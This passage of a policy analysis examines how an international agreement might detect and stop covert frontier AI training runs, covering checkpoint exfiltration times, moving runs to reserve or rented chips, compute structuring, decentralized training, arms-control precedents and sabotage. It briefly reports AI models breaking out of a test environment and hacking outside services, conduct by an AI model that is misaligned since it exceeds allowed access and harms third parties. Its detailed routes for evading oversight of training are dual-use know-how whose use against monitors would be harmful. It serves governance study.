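A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. During training, the program typically stores each weight in four bytes and keeps two four-byte running averages for it, so a full checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight, or 12 terabytes. Marin used this format, and Lablup's checkpoints come to just under 13 bytes per weight. A program that also saved a two-byte working copy of each weight and the weight's latest two-byte correction would need 16 bytes per weight.

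The copying time is

size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second.

| What the violator copies | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes |
| Full state, 12 bytes per weight | 12 terabytes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Full state, 16 bytes per weight | 16 terabytes | 3 hours 33 minutes |

Ten gigabits per second is modest for a large data center. At 100 gigabits per second, the 12-terabyte checkpoint would take 16 minutes to copy. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, an AI Frontiers article on protecting models from spies, says copying such files is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access to them.

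The training text can take up more space than the model. At four bytes per token, the 15.1 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon flagship's main training would fill about 60 terabytes and take 13 hours to send. But a violator needs only the part it has not used yet, and could probably get another copy, since much of this kind of text comes from the public web.

These times leave little room for a warning before a raid. A violator that stalls for a day after the other parties demand access can send out nine copies of the 12-terabyte checkpoint over one 10-gigabit line. Even a surprise raid would have to cut the site's connections within half an hour of the first alarm to prevent the weights from being sent out.

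By then, the violator has probably sent routine backups off site anyway, so a surprise raid mostly affects the age of its newest surviving copy. Even if the violator sends a checkpoint off site only once a week, a raid could destroy at most seven days of progress, about a quarter of the 29-day main training run in the earlier examples. Seizing the site's chips is the more lasting gain.

### Resuming on different chips

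Meta finished training Llama 3 in 2024 despite 419 unexpected interruptions. A shutdown by inspectors differs mainly in that the violator permanently loses the chips, so it can finish the run only if it can resume on others.

Software for this is improving. Google's *What happens when one machine dies* describes a test in which an engineer trained a small model on 48 chips in three groups and deliberately killed one machine. The program went back 88 steps to the last complete checkpoint, waited for a replacement and was training again within two minutes. In another mode, which the test did not use, training continues more slowly on the surviving groups while the replacement starts up. The software Marin uses can also add or drop groups of chips during a run, according to Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*.

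Marin also changed the type of chip partway through its run. The team trained on two groups of 256 Google v5e chips for the first 2.7 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the run, then moved to a more powerful block of v4 chips as soon as it gained access. It kept the optimizer state and tripled the amount of text per step to make better use of the new hardware. Training stayed stable apart from a brief spike, which the team blamed on an unrelated change to the model. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the finished model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 benchmarks.

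Both of Marin's chip types came from Google, but a run can also move between manufacturers. Levanter's *Hardware Agnostic Training*, a guide to Marin's training software, explains how to switch a run partway from graphics chips, such as Nvidia's, to Google's chips. The developer has to move the checkpoint and the training data.

A run can also continue after a cooldown, which lowers the learning rate to get a usable model. The Marin team did this after 3.8 trillion tokens, then found it had more time and raised the rate again over 2,000 steps. The team expected a large jump in prediction error but saw only a small, temporary one. A violator could therefore run a cooldown on its checkpoint after a shutdown, use the resulting model, and resume the main run months later once it found more chips.

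These examples involve small models and teams that chose their software partly because it is portable. A violator that had tuned its program to thousands of Nvidia chips might need weeks to get it working well on Chinese ones. That would delay the run but not destroy the work already done.

### Reserve compute

The time needed to finish depends mostly on the reserve compute, the chips the violator can still use. The table shows how long main training would take for a run of 10^25 FLOP that stops halfway, with H100s at 40% utilization:

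| Reserve chips | Main training from the saved checkpoint | Main training from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.5 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 145 days | 289 days |
| 100 | 4 years | 8 years |

Moving the run would add some time, and so would post-training. The chips also need enough memory to hold the run's state. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the 12-terabyte state of a trillion-weight model would fill 150 of them, and processing text would take more memory. A violator could keep part of the state in slower memory, but a few chips would still not be enough to finish a frontier model.

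A government that wanted reserve compute might find a large stock of smuggled chips already in the country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it took the allegations in court cases and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, allowed for false or exaggerated claims, and assumed that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, which gave a median of 700,000. The two estimates share some evidence, and both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has observed.

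The 10,000 chips in the example above would be about 1.5% of this stock, but a secret government project might struggle to collect them. Companies bought most of the chips to use them, many buyers took only a few hundred at a time, and collecting them would involve a lot of people. Chinese officials may also know where many of the chips are. If China wanted an agreement to work, it could put them on the register. But if it wanted to keep a hidden reserve, other countries' sales records would not show where the chips were.

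Late discoveries could still reduce this reserve because, as Epoch AI points out, catching a smuggler can expose their earlier shipments.

### Splitting the rest of a run into smaller jobs

A violator that lost its own site could also try to rent chips. A cloud company would notice a new customer who wanted 10,000 of them for two weeks, but the violator could split the work into smaller jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a large bank transaction into amounts too small to report. In the sequential version, each job stays below the reporting threshold and continues from the partly trained weights that the previous job produced. The jobs may use different accounts or cloud companies. Sequential structuring is the easiest kind because the training hardly changes.

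Seferis and Fist's remedy is to add up each customer's jobs. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer reserves, for how long, and how fast the connections between the chips are. From these records, a program would calculate each job's total compute and speed, pick out the jobs that could be training, and combine successive ones from the same customer. If their total exceeded the legal threshold, or if they ran fast enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, inspectors would look more closely. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest including jobs of about 10^24 FLOP or more.

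Disguising the jobs would not help much, because a violator can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training requires. Seferis and Fist accept that this will cause some false alarms, which they consider less serious than missing a real run.

The method depends on cloud companies that verify who their customers are and share their records. Seferis and Fist think this is practical because fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. The method would not reveal a government's own hidden site, and a violator using several front companies would be harder to catch unless someone could link the companies.

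Cloud records would also miss the part of a halted run completed before the move. Suppose a violator completed half of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in secret and rented chips for the rest. The cloud records would show only 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The speed test would still catch a violator who tried to finish quickly, since finishing in 60 days would take more than ten times the speed that triggers an inspection. But the inspectors would then have to recognize that the customer had started from an existing model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit for further training of existing models than for new runs, which makes this kind of violation easier to punish.

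### Training across scattered sites

Some companies already train one model in several data centers at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites Google's Gemini as an example. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites along a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. This would help a company that could not get enough power in one place, but it would be less useful for hiding the run, because each site would still use over 400 megawatts on average.

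Training over the ordinary internet lets developers use much smaller sites, but the runs so far have also been much smaller. The table compares four of them with Grok 4, the largest known training run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The compute figures are based on the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
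|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 0.0001% |

Cruz's *Orion-100B* calls its run the largest decentralized one, which is true by number of weights. But the run lasted only about two days and was meant to test the system, so Covenant-72B is the better measure of what decentralized networks can do. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and adds that it used specialized AI chips rather than home computers.

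*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave at any time. Each participant trained a complete copy of the model for 30 steps and then shared a compressed summary of the changes, which works out at about 2 gigabytes. When fewer participants joined than expected, the team extended the training schedule. The model scored 67% on MMLU, slightly above the 66% of Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, an older model of similar size that had trained on nearly twice as much text.

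A violator whose chips are spread across many sites could use the same methods. In the example, the remaining half of the 10^25 FLOP run requires about ten times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the network that trained that model performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that speed, the remaining half would take 64 days. An agreement may forbid runs far below the frontier, so the comparison with Grok 4 understates the relevance of scattered training.

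Splitting a training run across sites reduces the quality of the result. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site to get the same result. Internet-linked runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet-linked runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because it would be hard to bring enough chips together.

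The participants also have to exchange data, which may reveal them. Seferis and Fist expect even a thousandfold reduction in traffic to leave a large and regular pattern, though their evidence came from experiments with four servers. Covenant-72B cut traffic more than 4,000-fold compared with sharing every change at every step. A 2-gigabyte upload is no bigger than a film, so investigators would probably notice the pattern only if they were already watching the connection.

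If investigators found one of the sites, shutting it down would not stop the run. Every participant in Covenant-72B had the whole model, so the others could have continued. Orion-100B divided its model into 16 parts and kept each part on three chips in different places. Investigators who seized all three chips holding the same part could interrupt such a run, but only until the operators restored that part from a backup.

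### What would prevent a restart

Taking custody of the chips does the most to prevent a restart. Inspectors could remove the chips from the raided site, or disable them and seal the building. They would also have to watch the violator's lawful data centers, since a government with 100,000 registered chips could load the checkpoint onto some of them. The snapshots in Shavit's design could expose such a run. It would also help to keep one seized checkpoint. Because training changes weights gradually, inspectors could compare suspicious weights with the checkpoint to see whether one model came from the other.

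Secured storage would make it harder to take checkpoints out of a site. If a declared data center's outgoing connection were limited to 10 megabits per second, sending 2 terabytes of weights would take over 18 days, and sending a 12-terabyte checkpoint would take 111. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying drives out. AI Frontiers describes similar precautions at secret government facilities, which ban phones and drives and keep their computers disconnected from outside networks. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks. At a jointly monitored data center, the two approvers could come from different countries.

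This would guard against a developer that starts a run lawfully and then tries to finish it in secret. It would not help at a covert site, where the violator controls the network connection and physical access.

The other parties could also demand that the violator delete its checkpoints. Inspectors can verify deletion on any drive they hold by destroying it, or by filling it to capacity with random data and reading all of that data back to confirm that nothing else remains. But they cannot verify that no other copy exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a seized checkpoint contains no evidence of other copies. The site's logs may list transfers, but the violator kept those logs and could have altered them.

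No mathematical test can prove that someone doesn't have a copy of a file, because a person with a hidden copy can always give the same answers as a person without one. A test can only prove that someone does have the file, by asking questions that only its holder could answer. Inspectors could check the total for South Africa's uranium, but they can't do that for copies of a file. Witnesses can describe the copies they know about, and a violator that cooperates can make a hidden copy less likely, but some doubt will always remain.

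That doubt matters more when the violator has less reserve compute. According to the table of reserve chips, losing every copy of a half-finished run would set back a violator with 10,000 spare chips by 14.5 days, and one with 1,000 by almost five months. Deletion is therefore most useful when the other parties have already secured most of the chips.

A hidden checkpoint also loses value over time. After about five months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold yearly rate, training an equally good model from scratch would take no more compute than finishing a half-completed run. The old checkpoint would then no longer save the violator any time, unless the new methods also reduced the compute needed to finish the old run.

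## What has to follow detection, and how quickly

Raids, guards and sealed data centers require a government willing to act on its evidence. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this problem in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "After Detection—What?" American officials were then debating how to catch secret nuclear tests under a proposed ban. Iklé argued that even excellent inspectors would not deter a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction." *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the essay at length and considers how well it had held up after four decades.

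### Taking back the gain

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND memorandum, lists four kinds of reaction to a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may respond politically. It may also take military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further.

Restoring the situation does little to deter cheating. If the other side catches the cheater, the cheater ends up no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, and if nobody catches it, it comes out ahead. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." In symbols, the cheater can expect to gain

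(1 − p) × G − p × L,

where G is the value of the violation, p is the chance that the other parties discover it and take the gain away, and L is any further penalty. If L is zero, cheating pays unless discovery is certain.

In the earlier example, a secret model is worth $40 billion and has a 60% chance of being exposed. If the violator loses only the model when exposed, it can still expect to gain $16 billion by cheating. Deterring it would take an additional penalty of more than about $27 billion. If it could keep the model after exposure, the penalty would have to exceed about $67 billion. A response that removes the gain can therefore deter cheating with a much smaller penalty. For a violator that loses its site but keeps a checkpoint, the penalty needed falls somewhere between these two amounts.

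Punishment also hurts the countries that impose it. Iklé wrote that they must be visibly ready to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race, a "double sacrifice". The leader in Gan's model of an AI pause faces a similar choice when it decides whether to restart its program.

### Why governments may do nothing

*A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger, 1987) quotes Iklé, who expected democratic governments to have "serious political difficulties" in reacting to a violation. Public outrage fades quickly. Sanctions are hard to keep up and do more to restrain cautious violators than reckless ones. The injured country may also consider its other plans more valuable than reversing a violation that has already succeeded.

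That last reason affects when it is most useful to catch a training run. A government that responds during the run may stop the model from being completed. Once the model exists, responding still risks a trade deal or a summit but brings a smaller benefit, so the government may find it harder to justify.

Allies also make this harder because a violation rarely threatens them all equally. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear program, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's weapons. A secret AI project aimed at overtaking the United States might likewise worry the US government far more than the governments of Brazil or Indonesia.

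*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four violators: Germany between the world wars, the Soviet Union in the 1980s, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other side cared about stopping it. Germany took advantage of disagreement between Britain and France in the 1920s over enforcing its disarmament. On Iraq, only two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council kept insisting on full compliance.

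The Soviet case was the only one that ended peacefully with the violator backing down. In 1983, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometers from the nearest border. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar completely, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989.

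Ranger, a scholar at the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited Krasnoyarsk in 1987 as proof that the United States did nothing about violations. Two more years of pressure and a reforming Soviet leader produced the opposite result. But the United States had time to wait because a radar takes years to build and stays where it is. Six years after discovering a training run, a government would be dealing with several later generations of models.

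The cases Koch and colleagues studied show that a response often fails once a determined government has decided to cheat. Roberts likewise found few examples of governments restoring compliance, except where the violator's regime changed. Koch and colleagues selected only agreements that somebody had broken, so their cases can't show how often the fear of a response prevents cheating.

A government may also choose to keep its discovery secret. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken an international order, because other states learn how common cheating is and how much it threatens them. Governments that understand this reveal violations selectively. News of one covert AI training run might persuade other countries to start their own. Secrecy avoids that risk and lets the violator stop without public humiliation, but countries that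 have not seen the evidence are unlikely to join in sanctions.

### What can still work at each moment

The table shows the main responses and how well they work at each moment of detection. "Finished" means the model exists but the violator has not yet put it into use.

| Response | Before training | Midway | Finished | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Can clear up a mistake | Useful if the answer is due within days | Can help establish what the model is | Can help establish where it is running |
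| Inspection of the site | Can show what the chips are for | Can confirm the run while it continues | Can recover records | Can recover records and find copies |
| Halting the run | Nothing to halt | Works until the violator finds other chips | Too late | Too late |
| Custody of the chips | Prevents the run | Delays its completion | Limits use and the next run | Limits use if the sites are known |
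| Securing checkpoints | None exist | Works only if no copy is missing | Easiest while copies are few | Rarely possible |
| Barring deployment | Not yet needed | Can cover partial models | Most useful here | Requires a shutdown |
| Sanctions | May change the decision | Too slow to stop most runs | Punish, and restrict new chips | The same, if the model has not made its owner too strong |
| Release from one's own limits | Gives the most time to catch up | Works if restarting is quick | May come too late | May come too late |
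| Sabotage | Delays construction | Delays or damages the run | Reaches only known copies and chips | Reaches only known copies and chips |
| Force | Destroys chips | Destroys chips, but not distant copies | Limits use | Risks retaliation with the model's help |

Demanding an explanation is the easiest response, but it also warns the violator, which can copy a large checkpoint in under three hours. The other parties therefore need to decide before they ask what they will do if the violator refuses. Daley's rapid challenge process would at least keep the violator from delaying its reply for months.

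Barring deployment is mainly a response to late detection. Inspectors at registered data centers could check that nobody runs the forbidden model there, although a violator could still use it on a few unregistered chips. Sanctions cannot end a six-week run, but they can keep a violator from replacing lost chips. They can also help diplomacy. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to the 1994 agreement on its nuclear program.

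A country can respond to a violation by dropping its own limits only if it can still do what it had agreed not to do. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and, as Roberts points out, was not going to rebuild them in response to Russian cheating. A country that has scrapped its AI chips and dispersed its researchers would be in a similar position. One that has kept its data centers running for permitted work could start a new training run within days, but this would produce another of the models that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

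Defense avoids that drawback. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, National Interest (2014) argued against leaving the treaty in retaliation and recommended better tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe to deny Russia the benefit of its new weapon. Against a covert model that is good at finding software flaws, the equivalent would be to find and repair those flaws first. This helps whenever the run is detected, but a government that learns of it midway has more time.

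### Technical speed and political speed

A company that wants to stop its own training can do so almost at once. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which is about 0.001% of the 29-day main training run in the earlier examples. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern is discovered. It then expects staff to pause the affected work if the model has probably crossed an important security boundary.

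OpenAI built these controls after its own models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. On September 20, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1.

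Both pauses depended on an operator that wanted to stop. At a covert site, nobody outside the project can order a halt. The September pause ended after 11 days because the company decided it was ready to continue. A violator that halts a run under pressure could also resume it when the pressure eases.

Governments have taken much longer to respond to one another. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The first UN sanctions over Iran's nuclear program came more than four years later.

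| Date | Step | Days since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| August 14, 2002 | The opposition group reveals the site | 0 |
| February 21, 2003 | The head of the IAEA visits Natanz | 191 |
| September 12, 2003 | The IAEA's board gives Iran until October 31 to account for its program | 394 |
| October 21, 2003 | Iran promises Britain, France and Germany that it will suspend enrichment | 433 |
| September 24, 2005 | The board formally finds Iran in breach of its obligations | 1,137 |
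| February 4, 2006 | The board reports Iran to the Security Council | 1,270 |
| July 31, 2006 | The Council demands that Iran stop enriching uranium by August 31 | 1,447 |
| December 23, 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions | 1,592 |

Natanz was still under construction when the group exposed it, and the European talks slowed the work for a time. But in April 2006, eight months before the sanctions, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5%.

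The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make the next response faster. Under their "snapback" procedure, a complaint went first to a joint commission, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers or an advisory board then had another 15 days, and the commission a final five. After that, a party to the deal could notify the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote. The procedure could take up to 65 days, or longer if the parties agreed to extend it.

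Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, UN sanctions would return automatically, but only after a government started the process. Iran openly began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. Britain, France and Germany opened a formal dispute in January 2020 but did not notify the Security Council until August 28, 2025. The sanctions returned 30 days later, as the automatic process required, but governments had taken six years to start it.

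The 2015 deal also set a deadline for access to suspicious sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a disagreement, the joint commission had another seven to decide, and Iran then had three to comply. Defenders of this 24-day limit argued that traces of uranium would remain detectable for much longer. But a violator hiding a training run could copy a checkpoint and erase the original in far less than 24 days.

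Suppose the other parties discover the run in the earlier example on day 10. Main training ends on day 29 and the finished model is ready on day 42.

| Procedure | Time needed | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and halt at a cooperating company | About 31 minutes | 10 |
| Access to a disputed site under the 2015 deal | Up to 24 days | 34 |
| Snapback, once the Council has notice | 30 days | 40 |
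| Snapback, from the first complaint | Up to 65 days | 75 |
| From the exposure of Natanz to the first sanctions | 1,592 days | 1,602 |

Inspectors using the full access procedure would arrive five days after main training had ended. They would have eight days to act before the violator finished post-training, and sanctions that took effect on day 40 would not stop it either. An AI agreement would need access deadlines of hours or days and inspectors already in the country.

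### Evidence that people explain away

Even quick procedures begin with someone deciding that the evidence is good enough. In 1936, Germany began building the battleship Bismarck and supplied figures that put it within agreed limits. The German section of British naval intelligence thought the figures technically implausible. But the division's director and the navy's director of plans, who had both been heavily involved in negotiating a naval agreement with Germany the year before, insisted that the ship complied. According to Ranger, the ship was about 20% over the limit.

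Britain had better evidence against Italy but still did not act. That same year, the Italian cruiser Gorizia put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion aboard. The British measured the ship and found it at least 10% over the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. A government committee considered a protest but let the matter drop, because Britain wanted better relations with Italy and hoped it would join a new naval treaty.

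Officials can also act on a mistaken accusation. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States and Britain concluded that it was hiding large stocks of banned weapons. After they invaded in 2003, they found that Iraq had destroyed virtually all of them, mostly soon after the earlier war, as Koch and colleagues recount. Such mistakes make later accusations harder to believe. Even before the invasion, Roberts found that many American allies distrusted US evidence of violations, and suspected that some also found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

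Critics of the AI Futures Project's Plan A expect the same trouble with AI. The plan's monitors might find that a company can't account for some of its computing time. An official who had perhaps spent years defending the agreement in public would then have to decide whether the gap was a bookkeeping error or part of a covert project. The AI Futures Project anticipates some of this. Its list of ways the plan could fail includes regulators who defer too much to the companies they oversee.

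A violation is harder to prove when it is detected early, because an unexplained power load midway through a run is easier to dismiss than a witness who has used the finished model. A government is therefore likely to have its strongest evidence after the run is complete, when it can do the least about it. If an agreement requires indisputable proof before governments respond, they will mostly respond to finished models.

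### Deciding on a response in advance

Governments can limit such excuses by deciding how to respond before anyone cheats. Koch and colleagues recommend that they identify the most likely violations and choose their responses in advance. When the United States signed the ABM Treaty, it thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to build an illegal radar because the United States would almost certainly detect it. The Soviet Union built one anyway, expecting that it could tolerate the American reaction.

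The US Congress prepared a response of this kind in the 1930s. A naval law authorized two new battleships, but the Navy could start building them only if the president determined that another party to the 1936 naval treaty had begun building its own replacements. President Roosevelt made that determination, and the Navy built both ships. Ranger wanted similar provisions for the INF Treaty, including a halt to American missile reductions whenever the president or the Senate could not confirm that the Soviet Union was complying.

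An automatic response to a false alarm can do a lot of damage, so the first step should be easy to undo. A temporary halt to a training run meets this condition well because the developer can resume from its latest checkpoint if the run turns out to be legal. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used in its own cost estimate, leaving 10,000 chips idle for five days would waste $2.4 million. A government could easily refund that amount if it was wrong, and the parties could accept much weaker evidence for a five-day halt than for seizing the chips or bombing the building.

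The parties could reverse the default, as snapback does. If a government had not explained a suspicious site within, say, 48 hours, the halt would begin automatically, and only a joint decision could lift it. This would be easy to enforce at a data center where inspectors control part of the equipment. At a secret site, the halt would work only if the violator complied, but refusing would be a clear breach, regardless of how anyone interpreted the power data.

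### The American and Chinese incident channel

A challenge also needs someone on the other side to receive it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

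The talks therefore gave the two countries a way to raise an alarm but set no limit on training. The channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt call might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. If satellites found an unexplained Chinese data center, Washington could ask about it privately. But a right to ask about a site is much weaker than a right to enter it, and with no deadline for replies, waiting for an answer may use up the time gained by early detection.

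From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had a permanent body for such questions, the Standing Consultative Commission. Roberts recalls that one American defense secretary called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept." Ranger complained that Soviet representatives would deny a violation there and Washington would then describe the matter as being resolved. Private talks make it easier for a violator to back down, but they also help both governments avoid a quarrel over the violation.

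### Sabotage as a policy

A government that expects no honest answer may decide to attack the training run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the threat of such attacks. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without expecting a devastating counterattack.

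Their argument starts from the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. A country that builds it may be able to dominate all the others if it keeps control, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project in either case, and a large AI project is easy to damage. A government that understands this should expect to lose any such project before it is finished, and so should not start one.

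Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

1. Spies gather information about the project.
2. Covert saboteurs steal weights, degrade the training or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centers or their power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the fourth step will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect itself by burying a data center, since it might take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain the ladder to one another, agree not to fortify data centers, and build large ones far from cities.

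MAIM needs no treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without the threat of force would fail. But the threat could also help inspectors, because a government that fears an attack on its data centers has a reason to let outsiders confirm that the centers serve only ordinary customers. It might even accept a joint off-switch, which would give other countries something like OpenAI's halt order.

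The main objection is that governments won't know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, while a decisive advance may come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. Progress could also be too fast for spies to follow, or spread over too many laboratories. Espionage is also dangerous because the target can't tell whether a spy is checking its progress or stealing its methods.

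Errors in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. If the United States waited for better evidence and China really was close to superintelligence, it might lose its last chance to intervene. Each side would know that the other faced the same choice, which would tempt both to strike first.

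Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility is building a dangerous model, without revealing any secrets. AI Frontiers replies that no such tool exists yet and that governments can't count on having one in time. It still considers MAIM a useful starting point, if governments watch more than hardware and agree on clear thresholds for action.

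An agreement with a compute cap would set one such threshold. The other parties would then have to judge only whether a rival was running a large undeclared job, not whether it was about to reach superintelligence. But they would still have to find the site before they could sabotage it, and the projects that most need stopping are the most carefully hidden.

Covert sabotage also conflicts with deterrence. To deter anyone, a government has to make its readiness to attack widely known, but covert sabotage works best when the victim suspects nothing. The planners of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide similar cover. A victim that blames bad luck for its losses will lose time, but it has no new reason to give up.

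### Sabotage when a checkpoint survives

Large training runs already survive frequent breakdowns, so sabotage has to have an effect that ordinary breakdowns don't. The table gives rough delays for the 29-day main training run on 10,000 chips, assuming an attack on the chips comes halfway through and the latest checkpoint survives.

| Attack | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| A one-day power cut | 1 day |
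| Hidden damage to the training that goes unnoticed for 10 days | 10 days, plus the time to find the cause |
| Destruction of the chips, with 10,000 in reserve | The time needed to move the run |
| Destruction of the chips, with 1,000 in reserve | 130 days |
| Destruction of the chips, with none in reserve | 120 days or more |

The fourth row shows how much longer the second half of main training takes on 1,000 chips than on 10,000. The last row assumes that the violator builds a new data center in four months, the fastest time so far, and can fill it with another 10,000 chips. A violator that already had those 10,000 chips would probably build the data center even if it also had 1,000 chips in reserve.

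Hidden damage can set a training run back further than a power cut because it also spoils the checkpoints saved after it begins, so the violator has to return to an earlier one. Developers limit this loss by testing their models during training and keeping some older checkpoints. A violator that kept checkpoints as often as the K2-Horizon team did would have one from about every eight hours of a 29-day run. If the damage began on day 10 and the violator noticed on day 20, it could resume from a checkpoint saved around day 10. If it could not tell when the damage began, it might have to go back much further.

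Saboteurs who keep their access can attack again. Two outages of five days each would stretch main training from 29 days to 39. But once the violator recognizes an attack, it will look for the intruders and may move the run to a site they don't know about.

Stealing the weights, by contrast, leaves the violator's model intact but gives the attacker a copy, so the violator no longer has an exclusive advantage. That might be enough if the agreement is meant to preserve a balance between two rivals. But if the aim is to keep dangerous models from existing, theft would leave two governments with the model instead of one.

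If a checkpoint has already left the site, the delay from destroying the data center depends on how many chips the violator has elsewhere. A government that attacked without counting those chips would risk a war without knowing whether it would delay the model by a few days or four months.

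## A worked comparison of early, late and after-the-fact detection

How far a stop sets a violator back depends on when it happens, which copies survive and how many chips the violator has in reserve. A simple model with invented round numbers illustrates how much each factor matters. It is not a forecast or a published result.

Suppose that a covert run takes T days, including post-training, and spends its compute evenly. The other parties detect it on day t and stop it d days later, so its fraction complete is

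f = (t + d) ÷ T.

If f comes to 1 or more, the run finishes before anyone can stop it. Otherwise, a violator that kept its latest checkpoint and has reserve compute equal to a share r of its original chips needs

(1 − f) × T ÷ r

more days to finish. Without the stop it would have needed (1 − f) × T, so the stop delays the model by

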